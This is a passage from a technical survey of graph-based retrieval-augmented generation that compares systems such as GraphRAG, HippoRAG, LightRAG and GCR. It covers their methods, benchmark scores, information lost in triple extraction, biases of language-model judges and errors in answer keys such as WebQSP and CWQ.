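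GNN-RAG scores possible answers instead of triples. A graph neural network passes information along the links around the question's entities, giving more weight to relations that fit the question. It then estimates whether each node is an answer. A program finds the shortest paths from the question's entities to the best candidates, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model reads these paths and answers in one call. GNN-RAG reached 85.7% on WebQSP and 66.8% on CWQ.

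Mavromatis and Karypis found that the graph network retrieved at least one correct answer for 88.5% of two-hop WebQSP questions, against 82.1% for RoG's planner. RoG did better on single-hop questions, by 87.1% to 82.4%, because matching the question's wording to the right relation matters more there than searching deeply. Giving the language model the paths from both raised the scores to 90.7% and 68.7%.

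### The original scores

These results are history. The language models in them date from 2023 and 2024, and far stronger ones have replaced them.

| Design and answering model | Calls per question | Training | WebQSP hit rate | CWQ hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4 | Up to 22 | None | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| RoG, Llama 2 7B | 2 | Language model | 85.7% | 62.6% |
| GCR, GPT-4o-mini | 2 | Path-writing language model | 92.2% | 75.8% |
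| SubgraphRAG, GPT-4o, 200 triples | 1 | Small scorer | 90.9% | 67.5% |
| GNN-RAG, Llama 2 7B | 1 | Graph network and language model | 85.7% | 66.8% |

Making fewer calls to the language model saved time and money. On WebQSP, *Graph-constrained Reasoning* reports an average of 16.1 seconds per question for Think-on-Graph, 3.6 for GCR, 2.6 for RoG and 1.5 for GNN-RAG. Mavromatis and Karypis estimated that running Think-on-Graph with GPT-4 cost more than $800 in total, whereas GNN-RAG could run on a single graphics card.

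The accuracy figures cannot be used to rank the designs, because the answering models differ. Given 100 triples, SubgraphRAG scored 57.0% on CWQ with Llama 3.1 8B and 66.7% with GPT-4o. Both test sets also contain errors, and Li and colleagues could not reproduce Think-on-Graph's results from its published code.

They also found that more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training set, and vice versa. RoG had been trained on both sets. When they retrained it on each separately, its score fell from 86.7% to 82.2% on WebQSP and from 61.9% to 60.6% on CWQ. GCR's path writer was also trained on both sets, so the same overlap may have inflated its scores.

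All five designs suit questions with a specific answer. The overview by Bonifati and colleagues covers Think-on-Graph, GNN-RAG and SubgraphRAG, and lists none of them as suitable for abstract questions.

### Does a real path make an answer faithful?

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* reports that 100% of GCR's reasoning on correctly answered questions was faithful, which it defines as following a path that exists in the graph. This result follows from the design, because GCR's trie blocks every path that isn't in the graph.

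The guarantee is still useful because people can check a path that exists. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, Think-on-Graph gave an outdated name for a baseball team's spring training stadium. A user could follow the path to the outdated triple and correct it.

However, a real path may lead to the answer to a different question, as the path from Marie Curie to Poland does. On a test question about which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR followed a real path from her government position to Queensland and gave that as its answer. The correct answer was the district of South Brisbane. GCR can also reach a correct answer by a path that doesn't establish it. When asked for the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, GCR went from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and then to Thomas's parent Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is Ferguson's wife, but having a child together does not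 show that two people are married.

Guaranteeing that paths exist in the graph achieves little without fine-tuning. When a Llama 3.1 8B that had not been fine-tuned chose the paths under this constraint and ChatGPT gave the final answer, the hit rate on WebQSP was 28.3%, below the 59.3% that ChatGPT scored with no graph. With a fine-tuned path writer, the hit rate was 92.7%. The constraint was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from what the model had learned, including which real paths to choose.

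It is harder to establish whether a path caused the answer. GCR constrains the path but lets the model write the answer freely, so the two can disagree. With the constraint switched off, the system was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Its path led to Tampa, but it correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". Switching off the constraint left the hit rate on CWQ almost unchanged, but only 48.1% of the correct answers then came with a real path, so many of them evidently did not depend on one.

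Think-on-Graph also uses facts the language model learned in training. Sun and colleagues examined its correct answers on three test sets and found that roughly 20% relied only on such facts, while about 7% combined them with facts from the graph. In one example, the graph did not record Australia's majority party. The search found that Anthony Albanese was prime minister, and the model answered correctly by adding his party from its training.

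The model's contribution can be less obvious. One question was about the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. RoG retrieved two paths with the same relations. Both led to the St. Louis Cardinals, but one ended at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium. RoG gave the expected answer, Busch Stadium, and cited the path to it as its explanation. Neither path gives a reason to prefer its stadium, so the model must have used its own knowledge or guessed.

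Retrieved facts influence answers on average. With Llama 3.1 8B on WebQSP, Li and colleagues recorded a hit rate of 51.9% with no triples, 86.6% with the triples SubgraphRAG selected, and 33.5% with random triples that did not contain the answer. These averages cannot show whether the triples influenced the answer to a particular question.

A more direct test for a single answer is to change a fact on the cited path. Suppose someone changes Pierre Curie's birthplace in the Curie graph to Rome and adds that Rome is the capital of Italy. A system that relies on the path should now answer "Italy". If it still answers "France", the cited path did not determine its answer. Lewis and colleagues ran a similar test on text by giving their system a Wikipedia index from the wrong year.

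## Graphs built from documents (2024)

Think-on-Graph, RoG and similar systems of 2023 and 2024 need a curated graph that covers the question. Freebase and Wikidata cover well-known people and places, but nobody has built a graph of a company's emails or a law firm's case files. In 2024, several research groups used language models to build graphs directly from documents. Usually nobody checks the triples these models extract.

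Three systems from that year are still common points of comparison: Microsoft's GraphRAG, HippoRAG and LightRAG. All three are cases of online use.

### From text to graph

*In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) fits many such methods into one scheme. These three systems share most of their steps. Suppose a document contains the sentence "Marie Skłodowska was born in Warsaw in 1867 and married Pierre Curie in 1895."

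1. A program splits the documents into chunks of a few hundred words.
2. A language model lists the entities and relations in each chunk. Here it might write (Marie Skłodowska, born in, Warsaw) and (Marie Skłodowska, married to, Pierre Curie).
3. A program merges or links entries that seem to name the same thing.
4. The system builds an index, such as a set of summaries or a table recording which passage mentions which entity.
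5. When a question arrives, the system finds the matching part of the index and gives the language model the associated text.

Larger chunks need fewer extraction calls, but the model misses more in each chunk. On a sample of HotpotQA, GPT-4 found almost twice as many entity references with chunks of 600 tokens as with chunks of 2,400. GraphRAG therefore prompts the model to check whether it missed anything and, if it did, has it try again.

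Merging is harder, because the same person can appear under different names, such as "Marie Skłodowska" and "Marie Curie". GraphRAG merges only names that match exactly, while LightRAG uses a language model to help identify duplicates. HippoRAG instead links near-synonyms, which it defines as names whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.8. These links can outnumber the extracted facts. The graph that its successor, HippoRAG 2, built from 11,656 passages had about 1.1 million near-synonym links and 141,000 links taken from the text.

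### GraphRAG: a summary for every community

Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) designed GraphRAG, presented in *From Local to Global*, to answer questions about a whole collection, such as "What are the main themes in the dataset?" Plain retrieval handles such questions badly because it fetches only a few passages, and no small set of passages contains the answer.

GraphRAG's language model writes a short description of each entity and relation. If several chunks mention the same relation, the program combines the descriptions and gives the link more weight. The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves and few to other groups. It divides each community again until none can be divided further. The graph built from a collection of podcast transcripts had 34 communities at the top level and 1,310 at the lowest level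 tested.

One measure of a good division is modularity, the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected by chance. For the original five-triple Curie graph, the best division puts Marie Curie, Warsaw and Poland in one community and Pierre Curie, Paris and France in the other. Four of the five links fall inside a community, compared with an expected half, so the modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The remaining link, "married to", is the one needed for the question about Marie Curie's husband. Communities are better suited to surveying a subject than to following a chain of facts.

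The language model then writes a report on each community. For the smallest communities, the program adds descriptions of entities and relations to the model's input, starting with the best-connected ones, until the input is full. For a larger community whose descriptions don't all fit, the program replaces some of them with the shorter reports on its sub-communities.

GraphRAG answers a question using the reports from one level of this hierarchy. It shuffles the reports and divides them into batches. The language model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. GraphRAG discards answers rated 0 and adds the others to the model's input, most helpful first, until the input is full. The model then combines these partial answers into a final answer.

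### HippoRAG: weight that spreads from the question

HippoRAG is for questions with a specific answer. Its name refers to a theory that the brain's hippocampus stores an index to memories held elsewhere. Similarly, HippoRAG uses its graph only to find passages, and the language model answers from the original text.

When a question arrives, the language model picks out the names in it, and a program matches each one to the most similar node. HippoRAG then runs personalised PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. The nodes named in the question start with all the weight. In each round, part of the weight returns to the starting nodes, and the rest moves along the links:

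new weight of *v* = *r* × *s*(*v*) + (1 − *r*) × the sum, over every neighbour *u* of *v*, of weight(*u*) / links(*u*).

Here *s*(*v*) is the starting weight of node *v*, links(*u*) is the number of links at node *u*, and *r* is the share that returns. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues set *r* to 0.5.

Marie Curie is the only person or place named in the Curie question, so her node starts with a weight of 1. This example uses the original five triples, and weight can move along a link in either direction. In the first round, half of that weight returns to her node and the other half divides equally between the nodes for Pierre Curie and Warsaw.

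In the second round, half of the weight again returns to Marie Curie's node, which also sends 0.125 to each neighbour. Pierre Curie sends 0.0625 back to it and 0.0625 to Paris, and Warsaw sends 0.0625 back to it and 0.0625 to Poland. Marie Curie therefore has 0.5 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. France first receives weight in the third round.

| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
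|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 1 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.581 |
| Pierre Curie | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.172 | 0.156 |
| Warsaw | 0 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.166 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| Poland | 0 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

HippoRAG scores a passage by adding up the weights of the entities it mentions, counting repeated mentions. With one passage for each triple, the final weights give these scores:

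| Passage | Score | Needed for the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.746 | No |
| Marie Curie was married to Pierre Curie | 0.737 | Yes |
| Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 0.207 | No |
| Pierre Curie was born in Paris | 0.201 | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of France | 0.056 | Yes |

The passage about Paris and France shares no name with the question, but it scores higher than any passage about a capital with no connection to the Curies, which would score 0. HippoRAG gives the language model the top five passages, so the model would receive all three needed passages.

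The unneeded passages about Warsaw score slightly higher than the corresponding ones about Pierre Curie, because the algorithm ignores what the links mean. It passes weight along "married to" and "born in" links in the same way, and the word "husband" has no effect. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest letting relations guide the search as a future improvement.

HippoRAG works best when a question contains two clues. One example in the paper asks which Stanford professor works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. Either clue alone leads to many people, but weight from both collects at Thomas Südhof. HippoRAG ranked the passage about him first, while a plain retriever did not place it in the top three. HippoRAG also divides each starting node's weight by the number of passages that mention it, so a rare name counts for more than a common one.

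### HippoRAG 2: starting from facts

Relying on the names in a question discards the rest of it. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 of HippoRAG's errors and attributed 48 to this problem. For example, the system extracted only "Windows 8" from a question about when a browser's Windows 8 version became available.

*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same group's next system, HippoRAG 2, which compares the whole question with the triples. A language model discards any irrelevant triples from the five best matches, and the entities in the remaining ones become starting nodes. Passages are also nodes in the graph, each linked to the phrases extracted from it. They start with a small weight based on their similarity to the question, so plain retrieval also influences the result. If no triples remain, the system uses plain retrieval alone.

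For the Curie question, the filter might keep only (Marie Curie, married to, Pierre Curie). If the starting weight were split equally between the nodes for Marie and Pierre, and passage nodes were ignored, the final weight of Paris would rise from 0.045 to 0.105, the same as Warsaw's.

Matching triples made the largest difference. On three sets of multi-hop questions, HippoRAG 2 found an average of 87.1% of the needed passages in its top five. The average fell to 74.6% with the old method of matching names, to 81.0% without passage nodes and to 86.4% without the filter. The filter can also remove useful triples. Among 100 questions where the system missed a needed passage, the matched triples contained no phrase from the needed passages in 7 cases before filtering and 26 after.

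### LightRAG: entities and themes

Guo, Xia and colleagues (2024) designed *LightRAG* to answer both specific and broad questions without GraphRAG's community reports. A language model writes a paragraph about each entity and relation, and the system stores it under one or more search keys. An entity's only key is its name, but a relation can have several, including broad themes. For example, the link between Marie and Pierre Curie might have the keys "marriage" and "scientific partnership".

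For each question, the language model writes a list of specific keywords and a list of broad ones. The system compares the specific keywords with entities and the broad keywords with the themes of relations. It then adds the immediate neighbours of what it finds and gives the language model the stored paragraphs, with excerpts from the original text.

For the Curie question, "Marie Curie" would find her node, and its neighbours would add Pierre Curie and Warsaw. Paris is two hops away, so it would have to come from the other list, for instance if "capital cities" matched the link between Paris and France. HippoRAG can follow a chain of any length, but LightRAG cannot.

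LightRAG adds a document by extracting its entities and relations and merging them into the existing graph. HippoRAG can also add new links without rebuilding the rest. Methods that group entities into communities, however, still need a full rebuild, according to *A Unified Framework for Context-Aware and Relation-Aware Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Adding facts does not remove old ones, so if a new document corrects Pierre Curie's birthplace, merging alone leaves both birthplaces in the graph.

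### How the original papers tested the systems

| System | Texts | Questions | Main comparison | How answers were judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | Podcast transcripts; news articles | 125 for each collection, written by a language model | Plain retrieval; summarising all the text without a graph | A language model chose the better of two answers |
| HippoRAG | Passages from three multi-hop test sets | 1,000 from each set | Plain retrieval with ColBERTv2 | Comparison with known answers and passages |
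| LightRAG | Four collections, mostly textbooks | 125 for each collection, written by a language model | Plain retrieval; GraphRAG | A language model chose the better of two answers |
| HippoRAG 2 | Passages from seven test sets | 1,000 from each of five sets; 417 from the other two | Plain retrieval with NV-Embed-v2 | Comparison with known answers and passages |

Broad questions have no single correct answer, so Edge and colleagues had a language model compare answers in pairs. They first had a model invent five users for each collection, five tasks for each user and five questions for each task. The judging model compared each pair five times on each criterion.

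GraphRAG's answers beat those from plain retrieval on comprehensiveness in 72% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the collection and the level of the reports, and on diversity in 62% to 82%. Plain retrieval gave more direct answers. Results were mixed on how well the answers helped a reader understand the topic.

Edge and colleagues also tested a version without a graph, in which the model read all the source text in batches and combined partial answers as GraphRAG does. The best level of community reports beat this version on comprehensiveness in only 57% of comparisons for podcasts and 64% for news. For news, answers contained an average of 34.2 factual claims with top-level reports, 32.9 with the full text and no graph, and 25.2 with plain retrieval. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Most of GraphRAG's advantage over plain retrieval therefore seems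 to come from covering the whole collection. The graph reduced the amount of text the model had to read for each question, since the top-level reports contained less than 3% as many tokens as the source text.

None of these measures assesses whether the answers were true. Edge and colleagues note that comparing how often the systems fabricate information would strengthen the analysis.

Guo and colleagues generated their questions in the same way and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Overall, LightRAG beat plain retrieval in 60.0% to 84.8% of comparisons, with the widest margin on the legal collection, the largest of the four. It won 49.6% to 54.8% of comparisons against GraphRAG, which is close to an even split with 125 questions. Its clearest advantage over GraphRAG was in diversity, where it won 59.2% to 77.2%.

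HippoRAG was tested on questions with known answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions centre on named entities, its top five results included 89.1% of the needed passages, compared with 68.2% for ColBERTv2. It did slightly better than ColBERTv2 on MuSiQue (51.9% to 49.2%) and slightly worse on HotpotQA (77.7% to 79.3%). When it scored passages by the starting nodes alone instead of using PageRank weights, its average recall across the three sets fell from 72.9% to 56.2%.

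Better text-similarity models soon raised the standard for plain retrieval. In the HippoRAG 2 tests, Llama 3.3 70B answered from whatever each system retrieved. These are the average F1 scores over the seven test sets:

| Retrieval system | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 59.8 |
| Plain retrieval with NV-Embed-v2 | 57.0 |
| HippoRAG | 53.1 |
| GraphRAG | 49.6 |
| No retrieval | 38.4 |
| LightRAG | 6.6 |

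HippoRAG 2's lead came mainly from questions that need several passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 71.0 against 61.5 for plain retrieval, while on PopQA, a set of simple questions, the scores were 56.2 and 55.7. A competing group measured the low scores for GraphRAG and LightRAG, using questions with short factual answers, which neither original paper used. LightRAG scored so far below the result with no retrieval that the set-up probably didn't suit it.

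Each of these comparisons comes from the developers of one of the systems compared. *When to use Graphs in RAG* notes that, in other recent studies, graph-based systems frequently did worse than plain retrieval on real-world tasks. *LiteSemRAG* (Yue and colleagues, 2026) adds that the main designs are slower and more expensive because they call a language model for both indexing and questions.

### What extraction loses

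A triple holds only two entities and a relation. The triples from the example sentence about Marie Skłodowska included her birth and marriage but left out the years, 1867 and 1895.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found that models routinely fail to extract dates. In one example, the test question was when Jefferson Davis stopped fighting in the Mexican–American War, and the passage stated that he fought in the war (1846–1848). GPT-3.5 extracted neither date, so the graph did not contain the answer. Some later designs, such as the entity–event graphs in *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025), are meant to preserve the order of events.

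Extraction can also attach a date to the wrong fact. In another passage, the Portuguese town of Vila Franca de Xira "is said to have been founded" around 1200 by French followers of Afonso Henriques, Portugal's first king. The extracted triples present the founding as certain and give 1200 as the year in which Afonso Henriques was king, although he died in 1185.

Conditions and forecasts are easy to lose for the same reason. "This drug treats the infection unless the patient has kidney disease" can become (drug, treats, infection), which is dangerous advice for some patients. GraphRAG's standard instructions include a worked example for the model to imitate. In the example text, investors expect the US central bank's rate-setting committee to keep interest rates between 5.25% and 5.5%. The sample extraction lists the bank, its chair and the committee, but omits the forecast and the range.

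Written descriptions preserve more information than bare triples. In another example from Edge and colleagues, the description of a link records that one company owned another from 2016 until it went public. But the extracted material still omits the analysts' warning that the share price may not reflect wider trends.

Negation causes a different problem because PageRank ignores the labels on links. From "Pierre Curie was not born in Lyon", a model might extract the accurate triple (Pierre Curie, was not born in, Lyon), but Lyon would then receive as large a share of Pierre Curie's weight as Paris does. In one of LightRAG's examples, the link between beekeepers and bees has a description stating that beekeepers do not form individual relationships with bees. Without the description, the link would show only that the two are connected.

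Shared names can create false connections. The French novelist Alexandre Dumas had a son of the same name who was also a writer. If both appear as "Alexandre Dumas", exact matching gives them a single node with two birth dates and both men's books. HippoRAG 2's instructions include a real example, in which triples link both John Cassavetes and Sebastián Lelio to "Gloria" as its director. They directed different films with that title, but weight starting at the shared node would reach both men. Edge and colleagues consider GraphRAG resilient to duplicate entries for one entity, because these usually end up in the same community, but this does not help when one entry stands for two people.

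How much these losses matter depends on what the language model reads before answering. HippoRAG and HippoRAG 2 give it the original passages, so it can recover a missing date or condition if the search finds the right passage. Extraction errors can still make the search miss that passage, and Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attributed 28 of the 100 HippoRAG errors they examined to missing or incorrect triples. GraphRAG answers from reports that a model wrote from the extracted descriptions, so it cannot recover a detail lost during extraction.

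LightRAG supplies both descriptions and excerpts. When Guo and colleagues removed the excerpts, its win rate over plain retrieval rose from 67.6% to 74.4% on the agriculture collection, fell from 60.0% to 55.6% on the mixed one, and changed little on the other two. They concluded that extraction had captured the key information. However, the judge compared the answers with each other, not with the source texts, so it could easily have overlooked a missing date or condition.

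## Testing graph retrieval against plain retrieval (2025–2026)

From 2025, independent research groups ran the same tests on several systems such as GraphRAG, HippoRAG and LightRAG. They found smaller and less consistent gains than the original papers had reported, as well as faults in the tests.

### The same settings for every system

In *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) compared plain retrieval with six alternatives. They split the documents into chunks of about 256 tokens, used one embedding model, and had each system retrieve ten items by default. GPT-4o-mini built the graphs. Except where noted below, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers.

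The comparison included Microsoft's GraphRAG in two modes, global search and local search. Global search uses the community reports. Local search looks up entities that match the question and adds their relations and the most detailed reports. Another system, RAPTOR, groups passages and summarises them in layers, without a knowledge graph. The simplest graph system gave the language model only triples.

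Most questions in the Natural Questions test set need a single passage, while those in HotpotQA need two. A third set, MultiHop-RAG, has several types of question, including temporal questions about the timing of events. It also includes questions that the documents cannot answer, for which the right response is that there is not enough information. The first two columns below give F1 scores and the others give accuracy in percent.

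| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | MultiHop-RAG overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 96.0 | 67.0 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 91.5 | 58.4 | 49.9 | 85.7 | 70.3 |
| GraphRAG, local | 63.0 | 61.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 50.6 | 80.1 | 69.0 |
| GraphRAG, global | 54.5 | 45.2 | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 19.3 | 64.4 |
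| RAPTOR | 60.0 | 61.3 | 91.9 | 55.3 | 45.3 | 90.0 | 68.8 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 98.7 | 41.2 |

Plain retrieval did best on questions that a single passage could answer. HippoRAG 2 led by about three points on HotpotQA and on MultiHop-RAG as a whole. The only large gain was on temporal questions, and RAPTOR achieved most of it without a knowledge graph.

Among these six systems, a higher score on temporal questions always went with a lower score on unanswerable ones. With global search, the language model gave an answer to about four in five of the unanswerable questions. Part of the temporal gain may therefore come from the model answering more readily rather than from better evidence.

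On NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, graph retrieval's advantage on multi-hop questions almost disappeared. HippoRAG 2 scored 47.8% on these questions, plain retrieval 47.3% and GraphRAG's local search 47.0%. On questions about small details, local search scored 46.9% and plain retrieval 55.3%.

Incomplete extraction explains much of the poor result for triples alone. Han and colleagues found that the extracted graph contained only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions.

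The two approaches often succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, 13.6% of questions had a correct answer only with GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only with plain retrieval. Han and colleagues tried two ways to use this difference. The first had a language model classify each question as factual or reasoning-based, then sent it to the matching system. The second gave the model the results of both systems. With Llama 3.1 70B, choosing one system improved on the best single method by 1.1%. Combining both improved on it by 6.4% but required two searches per question.

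### How much of the gain is extra text

Ten items can contain very different amounts of text. On MultiHop-RAG, GraphRAG's local search supplied 9,770 tokens per question on average, while plain retrieval supplied 3,631. Han and colleagues therefore reran plain retrieval with enough extra chunks to match the longer input, using Llama 3.1 70B to write the answers.

| System | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable | Overall |
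|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, ten chunks | 94.9 | 56.3 | 25.7 | 91.4 | 65.8 |
| Plain retrieval, matched length | 96.0 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |
| GraphRAG, local | 92.0 | 60.2 | 49.1 | 88.7 | 71.2 |

The extra text closed about three quarters of the gap on temporal questions and nearly all of the overall gap. Han and colleagues conclude that input length cannot explain all the differences between the systems. This is true for temporal questions, where local search still led by five points, but a developer who wants a higher overall score could get almost the same improvement by retrieving more passages.

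### GraphRAG-Bench

*When to use Graphs in RAG* introduces GraphRAG-Bench, a set of 4,076 questions designed to show when a graph helps. Its texts are clinical guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of American cancer centres, and lesser-known novels from before the twentieth century, which a language model is less likely to have memorised.

The questions have four levels:

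- **Fact retrieval** asks for an isolated fact, such as the French region in which Mont St. Michel lies.
- **Complex reasoning** requires several facts from different parts of the text.
- **Contextual summary** asks for scattered information in one coherent answer, such as the role a Cornish boatman plays for visitors to the region.
- **Creative generation** asks for something new based on the text, such as a scene retold as a newspaper article.

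GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in the main test. Plain retrieval used reranking, in which a second program rescores the retrieved passages and keeps the best. The accuracy score weights factual agreement with a reference answer at 75% and similarity of meaning, measured with vectors, at 25%. A wrong answer on the right subject can therefore earn some credit, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the answers were correct.

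| Collection and level | Plain retrieval with reranking | HippoRAG 2 | HippoRAG | GraphRAG, local | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels: fact retrieval | 60.9 | 60.1 | 52.9 | 49.3 | 58.6 |
| Novels: complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 38.5 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Novels: contextual summary | 51.3 | 64.1 | 48.7 | 64.4 | 48.9 |
| Novels: creative generation | 38.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 23.8 |
| Medicine: fact retrieval | 64.7 | 66.3 | 56.1 | 38.6 | 63.3 |
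| Medicine: complex reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 | 55.9 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Medicine: contextual summary | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.9 | 41.9 | 63.1 |
| Medicine: creative generation | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 53.1 | 67.9 |

On the novels, HippoRAG 2 matched plain retrieval on single facts and beat it by at least ten points at the other three levels. On the medical guidelines, its lead in complex reasoning was only about three points, and plain retrieval did better on summaries. One likely reason is that plain retrieval left less room for improvement on the guidelines, where it found 86.5% of the evidence needed for complex questions, compared with 64.5% on the novels.

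Using a graph did not guarantee better answers. The original HippoRAG found 87.9% of the evidence for complex questions about the novels, far more than HippoRAG 2 (69.8%) or plain retrieval, but its answers scored lowest of the three. Only 58.8% of what it retrieved was relevant, compared with 85.8% for HippoRAG 2 and 82.1% for plain retrieval. The irrelevant material may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra evidence.

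The questions may favour graph retrieval because the higher-level ones join several triples from a graph that GPT-4.1 extracted from the texts. Every complex question about the novels is therefore based on a chain of triples much like those that HippoRAG 2 and its competitors extract, while questions from real users may not be.

The data in *When to use Graphs in RAG* also don't support its claim that plain retrieval gets worse as a collection grows while HippoRAG 2 remains stable. Plain retrieval's reported scores on the smallest collection of novels match its scores on the medical guidelines to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Between the two larger collections, of about 603,000 and 1,132,000 tokens, plain retrieval's score for complex reasoning rose from 41.3 to 43.2, and HippoRAG 2's fell from 56.7 to 54.3.

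### When a language model is the judge

GraphRAG-Bench has reference answers, whereas the original tests of GraphRAG and LightRAG relied on a language model as judge. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, tested this kind of judging by running LightRAG twice on the same questions and comparing the two sets of answers, which a fair judge should have rated about equal. GPT-4o-mini chose one set 90% of the time, and four other judging models also favoured one set over the other.

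The preferred answers were longer and came first in the judge's prompt. Further experiments separated three sources of error:

- **Order:** the judge favoured whichever answer came first, and this alone could produce a difference of more than 30 percentage points in win rates.
- **Length:** with order controlled, an advantage of 25 tokens in answers of about 200 tokens could produce a difference of more than 50 points.
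- **Chance:** in five repetitions of one comparison, plain retrieval won twice, a graph system won twice, and one repetition ended in a tie.

Zeng and colleagues then designed a fairer procedure. The judge scores each pair of answers in both orders and may declare a tie. The system with the shorter answer writes a new one about as long as the other, and the comparison runs 25 times.

They also replaced the questions. In the original method, a language model writes questions from a rough summary of the collection. When they applied it to the first *Harry Potter* novel, one question was about quantitative methods of predicting box-office success. Forty volunteers rated how well such questions could be answered from the novel, giving an average of 2.92 out of 5. The replacement questions, written from specific parts of a graph and the matching passages, averaged 4.40.

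The LightRAG paper had reported that LightRAG beat plain retrieval in about two thirds of comparisons on a collection of agriculture textbooks. Under the new procedure, it won 39.1%. The new procedure counted ties separately, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but plain retrieval did better than LightRAG overall. Fast-GraphRAG, which ranks its findings with PageRank as HippoRAG does, came first, followed by Microsoft's GraphRAG, plain retrieval and LightRAG. In comparisons that did not involve LightRAG, the gap between a system's wins and losses was always less than 8% of the questions.

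Some of the graph systems' advantages remained after the correction. On a collection of music textbooks, all three still gave more comprehensive answers than plain retrieval. Plain retrieval also did much worse on questions that drew on a large part of the graph than on questions about one entity or relation. The procedure also has weaknesses. Asking for a longer answer changes what the system would normally produce, and the new questions, like those in GraphRAG-Bench, came from an extracted graph.

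Han and colleagues found the same sensitivity to order when they compared summaries of meetings. With GPT-4o as the judge, GraphRAG's local search won on comprehensiveness in 97% of comparisons in one order and 12% in the other, for an average of 54.5%, close to an even split. Order mattered less with a newer judge, GPT-5.4, but the win rates still differed, at 44% and 12%.

They also averaged both orders for GraphRAG's global search mode, whose answers Edge and colleagues had found more comprehensive and more diverse than those of plain retrieval. On two sets of summaries, GPT-5.4 preferred plain retrieval for comprehensiveness in 97% and 92% of comparisons. Global search still led on diversity, winning 91% and 79% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge but only 57% and 54% with GPT-5.4. The questions concerned particular people or events, whereas Edge and colleagues designed the system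 for questions about the themes of a whole collection. The results therefore limit the original finding to questions of that kind but do not refute it.

### When the answer key is wrong

Tests on curated graphs such as Freebase avoid a biased judge by comparing each response with a fixed answer, which works only if that answer is right. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 test sets by hand and judged an average of 57% to be correct.

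The two most widely used sets did worse than average. In WebQSP, 52% of the 100 sampled items were correct, and in CWQ, 49.3% of 300 were. At these sample sizes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for WebQSP and six for CWQ, but even the upper ends of these ranges are poor for an answer key.

Some answers did not fit the question. WebQSP's answer to where the tennis player Andy Murray started playing is "2005". Others were out of date. The set lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. For many questions with several right answers, the answer key listed only some of them. Other questions, such as what to do in Atlanta today with children, could not have a fixed answer.

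Exact text matching causes further errors. When the answer key lists the Australian currency as "AUD", exact matching marks "Australian dollar" wrong.

These faults make the high scores of 2023 and 2024 hard to interpret. GCR scored 92.2% on WebQSP, far above the share of sound answers that Zhang and colleagues found. This may be partly because the hit rate requires only one of the listed answers, so an incomplete list has little effect on the score. It may also be partly because the system and the answer key both drew on Freebase, which closed in 2016. A program that looks up Peru's president there will find the same outdated name that is in the key, while a model with current knowledge will be marked wrong. Training on questions from the same set could also teach a model to reproduce the labellers' habits.

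Zhang and colleagues built a cleaner test set of 10,787 questions from Wikidata. GPT-4.1 explored part of the graph, then wrote a question, its answer, and a database query that should return that answer. A program ran the query and discarded the question if the query's result still didn't match the answer after up to three corrections. In a manual check, 289 of 300 questions and answers were correct.

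The table shows accuracy on this set. A language model checked any response that did not exactly match the answer key, so a correct answer worded differently could still count.

| Answering model | No graph | With graph retrieval | Given the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.3% | 27.3% (RoG) | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 59.0% (GCR), 59.9% (Think-on-Graph) | 84.9% |

Graph retrieval added about five or six points to GPT-4o's score. Supplying the exact facts from which GPT-4.1 had written each question added more than 30 points. No real system could be expected to find those exact facts every time, but the difference suggests that finding the right facts was a bigger obstacle than reasoning with them. Llama 2 with the right facts also scored much higher than GPT-4o with any of the graph systems.

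### What graph retrieval costs

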